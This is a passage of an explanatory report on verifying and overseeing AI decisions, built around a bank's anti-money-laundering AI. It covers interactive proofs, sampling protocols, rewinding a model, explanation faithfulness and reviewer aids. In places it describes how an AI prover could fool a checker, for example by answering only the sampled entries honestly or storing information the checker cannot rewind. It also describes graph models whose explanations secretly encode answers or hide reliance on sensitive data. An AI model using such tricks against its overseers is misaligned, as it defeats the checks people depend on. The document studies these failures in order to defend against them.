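This test is an interactive proof, a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers a weaker checker's questions. The protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the checker of a false one, except with a small probability.

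In theory, interactive proofs can establish many claims that have no known short certificate, including the claim that no loop passes through all 50 suspect accounts, but the prover may need an impractical amount of computing. *iSMC* (2026) applies interactive proofs to model checking, in which a program determines whether a design, such as a circuit, always behaves as required. The prover starts with claims about formulas that can be too large for the checker to examine. In each round, the prover and checker replace these claims with claims about smaller pieces, until the only claims left are about single variables and constants, which the checker can verify directly.

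Language models often fail at these conversations. In Shu and colleagues' 40 interactive tasks, the best system, Sol, succeeded at 24 and the weakest at 3. Of Sol's failed attempts, 43.8% included a clerical mistake, such as a badly formatted message or a lost record of earlier answers. Practical advice about keeping records and leaving time for the final answer raised a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Terra, from 9 successes to 14. Telling it how each puzzle was built and giving it a strategy raised the score to 22.

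### Training models to prove their answers

Developers can also train a model to produce proofs. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) does this with a small model that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of multipliers, −1 and 1, because 12 × (−1) + 18 × 1 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The checker accepts an answer only if it equals the sum and divides both numbers, so a wrong answer can never pass.

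The researchers compared several ways of training the model:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was the most accurate, but a user could not tell which of its answers were wrong. With the last model, a user can accept the 96.0% of answers that have a valid proof and examine the other 4.0%, about a third of which are wrong. With the second model, a user must examine 39.7% of the answers, nearly all of which are correct. A method that proves only some of the correct answers can therefore leave people with a lot of unnecessary work.

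Amit and colleagues wrote their checker by hand and proved it sound. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained both the checker and the prover. In one experiment, the checker had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure. With the best protocol, it learned to do this almost perfectly by questioning the prover, which helped most when the checker could not do the task alone. But the researchers call this a toy problem with a simple solution, in which the checker picks a node in one graph and asks for a similar node in the other. A learned checker also has no proof of soundness, so another prover might find a way to fool it.

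### Checking conclusions that rest on many judgments

So far, each question has had a purely mathematical answer. But whether a transfer fits a customer's line of business is a matter of judgment, and nobody can write a formula for it. Computer scientists represent such a judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. An oracle can also stand for a database or a laboratory test.

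*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that no efficient proof system can handle every computation that relies on an oracle. If a conclusion depends on each of 10,000 answers being right, the checker has to verify all of them. The paper's method is therefore limited to robust conclusions, which stay the same if a small fraction of the judgments they depend on are wrong.

Suppose the bank allows its AI to close an alert if at least 9,000 of the 10,000 transfers fit the customers' stated business. The AI judges each transfer and records that 9,500 fit. If fewer than 9,000 really fit, more than 500 of its judgments, or over 5%, are wrong. A reviewer who checks 60 randomly chosen judgments has at most a 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or about 5%, of missing all the wrong ones, and so has about a 95% chance of exposing a false finding. The same 60 checks would be enough if there were a million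 judgments.

Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol works like this:

1. The AI carries out the whole analysis and records every question that needed a judgment, along with the answer.
2. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the record and sends it to the checker. If the AI later changes an entry, the entry will no longer match the fingerprint.
3. It gives a cryptographic proof that the agreed procedure, applied to the recorded answers, leads to its conclusion. The proof is short, so the checker does not have to repeat the analysis.
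4. The checker picks entries at random, and the AI reveals them. The checker confirms that they match the fingerprint and gets an independent judgment on each.
5. The checker accepts the conclusion if everything matches.

Each step blocks a different way of cheating. Without the fingerprint, the AI could wait to see which entries the checker picked and fill in only those honestly. Without the proof, it could keep an honest record but report a conclusion that does not follow from it. The random checks prevent it from making up the judgments.

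The fingerprint and proof rely on cryptography, so a prover with enough computing power could break them. Chen and colleagues also describe versions that avoid cryptography, but these require more work from the checker.

### Rewinding the AI

Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with a saved copy of the AI model's exact state, which is possible only because the prover is a computer program. In their protocol, the AI first completes its record, and the checker then saves the model's state. The checker asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to fit. The AI also writes its record in an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many positions, so the checker can easily detect tampering by reading a few of them.

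This guarantee does not depend on cryptography, but it requires the checker to have full control of the machine. It fails if the model can save information in storage that the checker does not rewind. A bank that reaches its AI through a vendor's website cannot tell whether this has happened.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels of the image and is right 59.4% of the time. The checker had to verify whether a majority of such guesses, made from different sets of pixels, favored a particular digit. The researchers varied the number of guesses from 256 to about 67 million. The checker consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times regardless of the total, and the chance of accepting a false conclusion was below one in a trillion.

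These conclusions were unusually robust, since changing one would have required altering about 30% of the guesses. If altering 5% had been enough to change a conclusion, the checker would have needed about 550 guesses to be equally certain. The prover took about 60 times as long as counting the votes.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the checker could have estimated the majority from a random sample without a prover. The same is true of the bank's count of ordinary transfers. The protocol becomes useful when judgments depend on each other, such as when the AI's verdict on one account determines which accounts it examines next. Nobody has yet tested it on a realistic task of that kind.

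### Where these protocols fail

Many of the bank's conclusions are not robust. "There is no suspicious loop" can be wrong because the AI misjudged a single transfer. The next table shows how many of 10,000 judgments a reviewer must check at random to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong one:

| Wrong judgments in the record | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 60 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
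| 1 | 9,500 |

Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. If three people each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, their majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But this doesn't help when everyone overlooks the same thing. A majority vote of the uninstructed developers in Braz and colleagues' experiment would have missed the exposed user data.

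Another problem is that the theory assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, and human reviewers don't. Suppose the AI's record is entirely correct and reviewers make mistakes 10% of the time. Sixty checks will produce about six disagreements, so a rule that rejects the record after one disagreement will almost always reject an honest AI. The bank would have to tolerate some disagreements and distinguish a disagreement rate of 10% from one of 14%, which is what reviewers would produce if 5% of the record were wrong. Keeping the chance of rejecting a correct record and the chance of accepting one that is 5% wrong to about 5% each takes roughly 700 checks instead of 60.

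The checker also needs a full description of the procedure, including which judgments the AI must make and how they combine into a conclusion. For a trained model such as OCBC's, this description could be the model itself. The AI could then prove that it ran the model correctly, but the model might still be wrong about the customer. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when nobody can describe how to do it. To use their method, a bank must first write down how its investigators reach a decision.

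Debate uses a second AI to look for mistakes. It does not require robust conclusions, but it assumes that one of the two AIs is truthful.

### Tests and proofs for code and mathematics

In programming, the most common evidence is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test covers only that input, while a machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. The proof shows that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and separate software verifies each step of the proof. People then have to inspect the specification instead of the program.

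*GCD* (2026) describes such a proof for a function in the Go programming language's standard library. The function computes greatest common divisors and the same kind of multipliers that Amit and colleagues used as certificates. Ordinary code reviewers can't be expected to work out the complicated argument for why it works. With the proof, they only need to compare a handful of small functions with mathematical descriptions of what those functions should do.

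The work also exposed a bug in the code that updated the multipliers. An AI agent at first assumed the code was correct and repeatedly failed to prove it, then correctly suggested that the code was at fault. An AI's repeated failure to prove that a program is correct is therefore a reason to examine the program.

Tests and proofs matter more as AI produces more code than people can read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Reading that much code in that time would mean almost 49,000 lines a day. A translation is easier to test than a new program because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. But this comparison does not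 check inputs nobody tried, reveal mistakes carried over from the old program, or rule out new security weaknesses.

Mathematics allows stronger guarantees because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. Nobody needs to read all of it to trust the individual steps, but people still have to trust the checking software. They also have to confirm that the formal statement and definitions mean what mathematicians intend, because the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

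The bank could use a machine-checked proof that its own loop-searching program returns every loop that meets the bank's definition. An empty result would then be reliable evidence that the records contain no such loop. The proof would not establish that the definition covers the ways people actually launder money.

### Laboratory measurements as certificates

A laboratory measurement is the closest thing to a certificate for a molecule. A chemist can test whether a compound binds to its target without knowing why the AI chose it, and the AI's arguments can't change the result. But measurements can mislead, as in the aptamer study, so laboratories need control experiments.

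The main drawbacks are cost and delay, which depend heavily on how hard the compound is to make. Suppose making and testing a compound costs $2,000 and takes six weeks. Testing 107 compounds would then cost $214,000. If 17 of them worked, as in *MoLRSI*, each success would cost about $12,600. A company can save time by testing compounds in parallel, but if the AI needs the results of one round to design the next, three rounds take 18 weeks. Compounds already on the shelf are cheaper and faster because the laboratory only has to test them.

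Companies usually test only the compounds that the AI recommends. If the AI wrongly rejects a good compound, nobody makes it, so the mistake goes unnoticed. The bank has the same problem with its closed alerts. A company can measure how often this happens only by also testing some of the rejected compounds.

### Proofs over confidential data

Sometimes the checker is not allowed to see the evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to sell an AI-designed drug candidate. A potential partner wants proof that the molecule works, but could recover its secret structure by analyzing a sample. The ideal solution would be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

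Many ordinary computations have zero-knowledge proofs, but Chiesa and colleagues prove that some computations that rely on an oracle cannot have them, even if the checker has plenty of time. Suppose the company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test. It could invent the test results and otherwise behave like an honest company. A partner who never asks the laboratory about that molecule would see the same messages either way. To catch the lie, the partner would have to ask about the molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

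The laboratory can solve this by adding a digital signature to each result. The company can then give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds genuine signed results supporting its claim. The partner learns that the claim is true but does not see the structure or the individual results. Similarly, a bank could prove to a regulator that it followed an agreed procedure without handing over its customers' transfers. In both cases the signer sees the confidential data, and everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key safe.

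Signatures also remove the need for robust conclusions, because the proof covers every signed answer and the checker does not have to rely on a sample to find errors. This works well when a database or laboratory would have produced the answers anyway. It is much less useful when the answers come from people, who would have to make and sign all 10,000 judgments.

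## Reviewing with diagrams, explanations and AI critics

Most closed alerts will arrive without a certificate, because "nothing here looks suspicious" is a judgment, so a person has to judge the records. The bank can help with a display that cuts the data down to a readable size, an explanation of how the AI reached its decision, or a critic, meaning a second AI model that looks for faults in the first one's answer. Each aid draws the reviewer's attention to some records and away from the rest, so it can lower the catch rate as well as raise it.

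### Displays that filter or summarize

People lose track of paths in drawings of about 100 nodes, so a usable drawing of the bank's 2,000 accounts has to leave most of them out. For instance, it can hide small transfers or show all of one company's accounts as a single node.

Leaving out transfers and merging accounts can both hide a payment loop. If the display omits transfers below $1,000, it won't show a launderer who moves $900 at a time. Even a filter that hid a random 20% of transfers would break most loops of four, because all four transfers would remain only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. If money goes from A to B to C to D and back to A, and one company owns both A and C, merging those two accounts makes the loop look like ordinary two-way trade with B and D.

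A reviewer can notice this only if the display shows what it left out, such as "8,700 transfers hidden, total value $2.1 million", and lets the reviewer restore those transfers. The bank can also plant loops in test records and check whether they are still visible after the software filters and merges the data.

Some newer displays use a language model to decide what to draw. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested one for people who oversee AI coding agents. A language model reads the project's files and draws them as a graph, which is meant to have at most eight modules, each labeled by what it does. The developer can click on a module for more detail. Sixteen developers made three successive changes to a project with the same coding agent. Half the developers had the graph and half had only a chat window. Both groups finished every task and scored about the same on the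 main test of how well they understood the project. The graph group better understood how the parts related, but found the work more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less. To verify something, they used ordinary programming tools.

The experiment had eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Lower trust is also hard to interpret, since it helps only if people become more suspicious of the changes that are wrong.

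A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes asking the coding agent to trace its own changes and draw a diagram of how data flows through them. The developer finds this helpful for checking that the main components are in place. But if the agent has misunderstood how two components connect, the diagram may contain the same misunderstanding. Conventional software can extract many of these connections directly from the code, and its mistakes are at least unrelated to the agent's.

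Displays can also summarize quality. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) plots 103 research papers written by an AI system, placing similar papers close together and coloring each by the score an automated reviewer gave it. This helps a person choose where to start reading. But the colors don't show flaws the automated reviewer missed, and Pal and Mueller warn that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors they are meant to find.

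### How software explains a graph model's decision

An explanation is supposed to show which parts of the data led to the decision. The usual model for this kind of data is a graph neural network, which represents each account by a list of numbers. In each round, the model updates every account's numbers using those of the accounts linked to it by transfers. After two rounds, an account's score depends on everything within two steps of it, which is roughly 100 transfers in the bank's graph, where the average account takes part in ten.

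*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced a widely used way to find the ones that matter. It looks for a small subgraph, a selection of accounts and transfers, that is enough on its own to make the model give the same answer. Formally, it looks for the subgraph G_S and the account features X_S that maximize

MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S), with G_S no larger than a chosen limit.

Here Y is the model's prediction, MI is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is fixed once the model is trained, so the search is for the small subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about Y.

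Trying every selection would take too long, since there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six transfers out of 100. The method works like this instead:

1. Give every transfer a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Run the model with each transfer's influence scaled by its weight.
3. Adjust the weights slightly, so that the original prediction becomes more likely and the total weight becomes smaller.
4. Repeat until the weights settle, then show the transfers with the highest weights.

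This procedure may settle on a reasonable selection rather than the best one. It also doesn't show whether a transfer counted for or against the prediction, as *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) points out. A reviewer might take a highlighted transfer as a sign of guilt when it lowered the score.

The size limit can also hide part of what the model's decision depended on. *GraphXAIN* (2024) cuts the selected subgraph to seven nodes and seven features, then has a language model turn it into a readable story. The limit of seven comes from a 1956 theory about how much people can hold in mind. If the decision depended on 30 accounts, the story would leave out 23 of them and still read just as smoothly.

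Explanations of this kind suit escalated alerts better than closed ones. When a model finds nothing suspicious, almost any few ordinary transfers would produce the same answer, so a reviewer learns little from the highlighted ones. For closed alerts, a counterfactual explanation may be more useful. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes this as the smallest change to the graph that would alter the prediction. For example, the bank's AI might have escalated an alert if D had also sent $3,000 to A. A reviewer could then look for signs that D paid A in some other way, perhaps through another bank.

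### Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model actually used. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) sets out two common scores, which both come from changing the model's input and running it again. Suppose the AI explains an escalated alert by pointing to a loop of four transfers:

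| Transfers the model receives | Laundering score |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.90 |
| All except the loop | 0.20 |
| Only the loop | 0.85 |

Removing the loop lowers the score by 0.70. This drop, called Fidelity+, should be large. Fidelity−, the drop from keeping only the loop, should be small, and here it is 0.05. Their difference, 0.65, summarizes both.

A correct explanation can still score badly on faithfulness. Suppose the records contain two separate loops, and either is enough for the model to give a high score. Removing one loop changes that score very little, so each loop is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines sufficiency and necessity in a single measure of faithfulness and proves that, on some tasks, the smallest subgraph that determines the prediction has a faithfulness of zero. One loop would be enough for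 an investigator who wants one clear piece of evidence, but an auditor who wants to know everything the model relies on would need both.

An explanation can also be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another, as Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. A vendor's statement that its explanations are "95% faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor also names the measure.

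Some developers try to avoid the problem with self-explaining models, which are meant to give faithful explanations by first selecting a subgraph and then basing their decision on it. But Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that these models can make accurate predictions while their explanations have nothing to do with how the models reach those predictions.

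For example, the part of the model that selects the subgraph has access to all the data, so it could detect laundering by itself. It might then highlight the account that collects the bank's monthly fees whenever a customer looks suspicious, and a payroll account whenever a customer looks innocent. The second part would only have to learn this code. The model's decisions would be accurate, even when tested with only the highlighted account, but a reviewer would learn nothing about the laundering.

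Azzolin and colleagues found that such explanations can arise naturally in training, and that an attacker can also plant them to hide a model's use of sensitive information, such as a customer's ethnicity. Most existing measures of faithfulness can miss them, but a new measure the researchers propose caught both kinds in their tests. An adversary can also tamper with the data, changing a few edges in a graph so that the prediction stays right but the explanation changes drastically, according to *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025).

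The bank can test an explanation method on a case where the right explanation is known. *GRAFT* (2026) did this by training models on data with an added feature that was meaningless but gave away the answer, so that the models would learn to rely on it. Its explanation method ranked the planted feature among the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and model, and first in nine. The bank could run the same test on a copy of its own model. A method that misses an obvious shortcut is unlikely to find a subtle one, though a method that passes may still miss subtle shortcuts.

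### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not improve people's decisions. Two experiments tested this with three professional fraud analysts and real purchases from a large online retailer. The experiments are several years old, and the explanations covered single purchases rather than graphs, but the design is still worth copying at a bank.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the details of each purchase, then added the fraud score from the retailer's model, and then added an explanation of the score. Three methods, LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP, produced the explanations, each of which listed the six features that had raised or lowered the score most. The researchers used only purchases for which the model's prediction was uncertain, and selected them so that half were fraudulent.

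Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's review queue, and analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. Two further groups of purchases came with fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

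| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and fraud score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
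| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| The same, with random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| The same, with irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

The 2021 results suggest that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy, although this improvement was not statistically significant. In 2022, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and showing random features instead worked about as well.

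The share of fraud probably accounts for much of the difference. Analysts who are used to mostly honest customers approve most purchases. In the 2021 experiment they approved about three quarters of the purchases, but half were fraudulent, so many approvals had to be wrong. Other things also changed between the experiments, so the effect of the fraud rate alone is unknown.

Accuracy is also a poor measure at the realistic fraud rate, since approving every purchase would be 85% accurate, more than any row of the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the possible revenue the analysts' mistakes would cost. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongly declined purchase as 0.8 times the price. By this measure, none of the aids, including the score, made a significant difference.

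The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. If the retailer had only asked its analysts whether the explanations helped, it would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Three analysts are too few to settle the matter. They saw the kinds of information in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. Each row for 2022 also includes only about 75 frauds. The analysts declined 49% of these with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. The drop could be due to chance, or it could be a serious loss.

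Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, followed up by training programs, as simulated analysts, to detect fraud from the same information the people had seen. Adding explanations did not measurably improve the programs' results either. This makes sense because the explanations were calculated from the purchase details and the model, and contained no new facts about the customer. The real analysts said in interviews that when a purchase is legitimate, all its features can seem about equally important. The bank's reviewers would have the same difficulty with explanations of closed alerts.

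### Research that makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Reviewers who try to verify an AI's explanation independently don't always correct a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people without specialist knowledge answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. An AI model was right about 75% of them, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

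In the first experiment, 192 people questioned the AI in a chat for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still below the AI's 75%.

In the second, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. After their research, people in both groups had become more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer.

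Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. The bank's reviewers could easily do the same. Suppose the AI closes an alert because the customer is a registered bakery, pays a flour mill every month and has no circular payments. A reviewer confirms the registration and the payments to the mill and, reassured, approves the decision. But a launderer running a real bakery would pass both checks. Only the third claim distinguishes the launderer from an honest baker, and it is the hardest to check.

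Ten other participants researched without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had the AI's help, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do better alone, but the spread of scores suggests that seeing the AI's answer first may pull good and bad researchers toward the same result.

The bank could ask reviewers for a verdict before it shows them the AI's decision. But if their queue contains only closed alerts, they already know what the AI decided. Mixing in some escalated alerts would solve this.

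The experiments used older AI models and simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues say their results show little about scalable oversight in general. They also reexamined the more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant had beaten the AI alone. On the specialist exam questions, people did worse when they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. Part of their success may have come from answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest, which works only while people know things that the AI does not.

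### Whether people improve on the AI's decisions

Recchia and colleagues also discuss a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, with losses on decisions and gains on creating content. The combination tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, and to beat both when the people were better. The experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and the later ones showed no overall effect in either direction, so the averages may not apply to current systems. Still, adding a human reviewer to an AI that already outperforms the reviewer may worsen results.

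The bank's figures show how the loss can arise. Suppose the reviewer who catches 25% of wrong closures and mistakenly objects to 2% of right ones has the final say on all 9,500 closed alerts. She corrects 15 wrong closures but reverses 189 right ones, so the number of errors rises from 60 to 234.

Her review may still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. If each of her 204 objections leads to an investigation rather than a frozen account, the investigations would cost about $2,000 to $6,100 by the earlier estimate and could expose 15 launderers the AI missed. The bank should treat her objections as reasons to investigate, and judge the arrangement by its cost and the launderers it exposes. An aid that halved her mistaken objections would be useful even if her catch rate stayed the same.

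### Critics that look for faults

A critic could help with confirmation bias because it gives the reviewer reasons to doubt the AI's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half the participants read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers before they started chatting. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions the AI had gotten wrong. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. It still matters for oversight, because those are the questions on which a reviewer can make a difference.

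Critics can also save time. Suppose the bank's critic objects to 70% of the wrong closures and 5% of the right ones. It raises 514 objections, 42 of them justified. Reading all 9,500 closed alerts for four minutes each would take 633 hours and catch 15 wrong closures. Checking each objection for 30 minutes would take 257 hours and catch about 34 wrong closures, if reviewers recognized 80% of the justified objections.

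This arrangement has two dangers. The first is that only one objection in 12 is justified, so reviewers may get used to dismissing objections. The second is that nobody looks at the 18 wrong closures the critic missed. If reviewers do continue to read other alerts, they may take the lack of an objection as a sign that the closure was correct. To find out whether they do, the bank has to include errors the critic misses in its tests and calculate the catch rate for those separately.

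In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, the 2024 controlled experiment described earlier, reviewers found only minor extra issues with ChatGPT's help. Current models are much better at finding bugs, but there is still a risk that people look mainly at what the AI flags.

What a critic highlights also matters. Chou and colleagues describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers edited AI-suggested code faster and with better-targeted changes when the parts they would probably need to edit were highlighted. Highlighting the parts the AI had considered least probable had no such effect. An AI's uncertainty about its wording is therefore a poor substitute for predicting where it is wrong.

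Like a second reviewer, a critic helps most if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. If both are the same model, they may overlook the same payment loops. In Tsegai and colleagues' security experiment, having a model review its own conclusion made the results worse. Instead of using a single critic, debate has two models argue before a judge.

### How developers oversee coding agents

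Programmers already use all of these aids, and recent interviews show how they combine them. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers oversee agents in four ways: they set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it while it runs, and review the result. Few watch closely, partly because they give the agent small tasks that it finishes quickly. They talked mostly about reviewing the result.

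In this review, they rely on shortcuts:

- **The plan.** They check the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it.
- **The tests.** They treat code that passes its tests as correct.
- **A quick look.** They skim summaries, file lists and the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- **Trust.** They accept the agent's work when they don't know the subject.

A developer who had published a feature in a programming language he had just learned said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A record of his review would look complete, but his approval was weak evidence that the code was right. Another developer gives the same request to two agents and is more confident when they agree, but their agreement helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

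Some of the shortcuts are reasonable. Tests run the code, so they can show that it is wrong, unless the agent wrote them from the same misunderstanding. A plan can't do this, because it only describes what the agent intended. One developer thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Others still read every line, particularly when colleagues depend on them to know how the code works.

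Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, found similar pressures in interviews with five practitioners and a survey of 50 graduates of their institution's computer science program. One interviewee said that reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described some of the results as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". The interviewees' teams have responded by writing more detailed specifications and turning recurring rules into automatic checks, so that reviewers can concentrate on whether a change suits the system as a whole. Of the 50 graduates surveyed, 23 wanted more support with standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

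These studies record what people say they do, mostly at companies with plenty of money for AI. They do not measure how many defects the shortcuts let through, or how much understanding reviewers lose over time by relying on them.

### Choosing an aid

The bank should choose aids that link each node in a diagram, each sentence in an explanation and each objection from a critic to the raw records of the transfers behind it. The reviewer should also be able to see nearby transfers that the aid left out. For two of the three explanation methods, Martin and colleagues' simulated analysts did almost as well when they saw only the fraud score and the explanation as when they also saw the other details. Hiding those details could save real analysts time, but they would then be unable to notice when the explanation was wrong.

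Review aids should also not come only from the system under review. The bank can extract its diagrams directly from the payment database, run its loop search as a separate program, and use a critic from another developer. When the AI has to supply the explanation, as with a self-explaining model, the bank can remove the highlighted transfers and see whether the decision changes. That test can be unreliable, so the bank should also plant known shortcuts and check whether the explanations reveal them.

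Finally, an aid has to raise the measured catch rate. The bank can test this by having reviewers judge comparable sets of alerts with and without the aid, at the fraud rate and speed of their normal work where possible. With 60 wrong closures in each set, a rise in the catch rate from 25% to 50% would be clear, with a 95% confidence interval for the improvement of roughly 8 to 42 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35%, the bank would need about 330 wrong closures in each set. The bank should also test a third set with a fake version of the aid, such as randomly highlighted transfers, because simply seeing something new on the screen may change how people work. If the real aid does no better than the fake one, the bank can drop it and give reviewers the time to read more transfers.

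## Splitting a decision into parts people can judge

Even with good tools, a reviewer may be unable to judge a whole alert. The bank can then try decomposition, splitting the decision into smaller questions whose answers together settle it. This works well for some decisions about structured data but gives a wrong answer for others, even when every reviewer makes no mistakes.

### How to split a decision

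Suppose an alert concerns a bakery that received $60,000 last month, and the AI closed it because the bakery's income explains the deposits. The bank can check this in five steps:

1. **State the decision as a claim.** "At least 95% of the $60,000 came from selling bread." Nobody can split a claim like "nothing looks unusual", because it is unclear what would settle it.
2. **List the sub-claims that would settle it.** The money came from a hotel, a school, a supermarket and two cafés. Each sub-claim is that one customer's payments match its orders.
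3. **State the rule that combines them.** Add up the matching payments. The claim holds if they come to at least $57,000.
4. **Assign each sub-claim to someone able to judge it.** A reviewer can compare the hotel's payments with its orders without seeing the rest of the file.
5. **Check the split itself.** Could the claim be false even if every sub-claim were true?

In this case it could, because the five customers' orders might each look reasonable but add up to 40,000 loaves when the bakery can bake only 15,000. A reviewer who checks only one customer would not notice. The bank can catch this by having each reviewer report the number of loaves and adding a sixth sub-claim, that the bakery could have baked the total.

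Step 4 can fail too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting a decision helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and that experts may still disagree about some parts. The bank can test how reliably people judge the parts by planting errors in sub-claims and measuring how often they are caught.

If nobody checks how an AI splits a question, the parts can leave out what people need to judge. In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the AI model GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine sub-questions and answered them. People answered the 20% or so for which the model reported low confidence, and the model combined the results. Some of the questions were about whether an AI in a conversation was deceiving someone. For these, GPT-5-mini wrote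 sub-questions about the topic of the conversation, such as the gardening advice it contained, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy on these questions did not improve.

Results elsewhere were mixed. Splitting raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that required web searches and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science. Each figure is based on about 30 questions or fewer. People answered only 0.5% of the sub-questions about long texts, so the AI must have produced nearly all of the 25-point gain.

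### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

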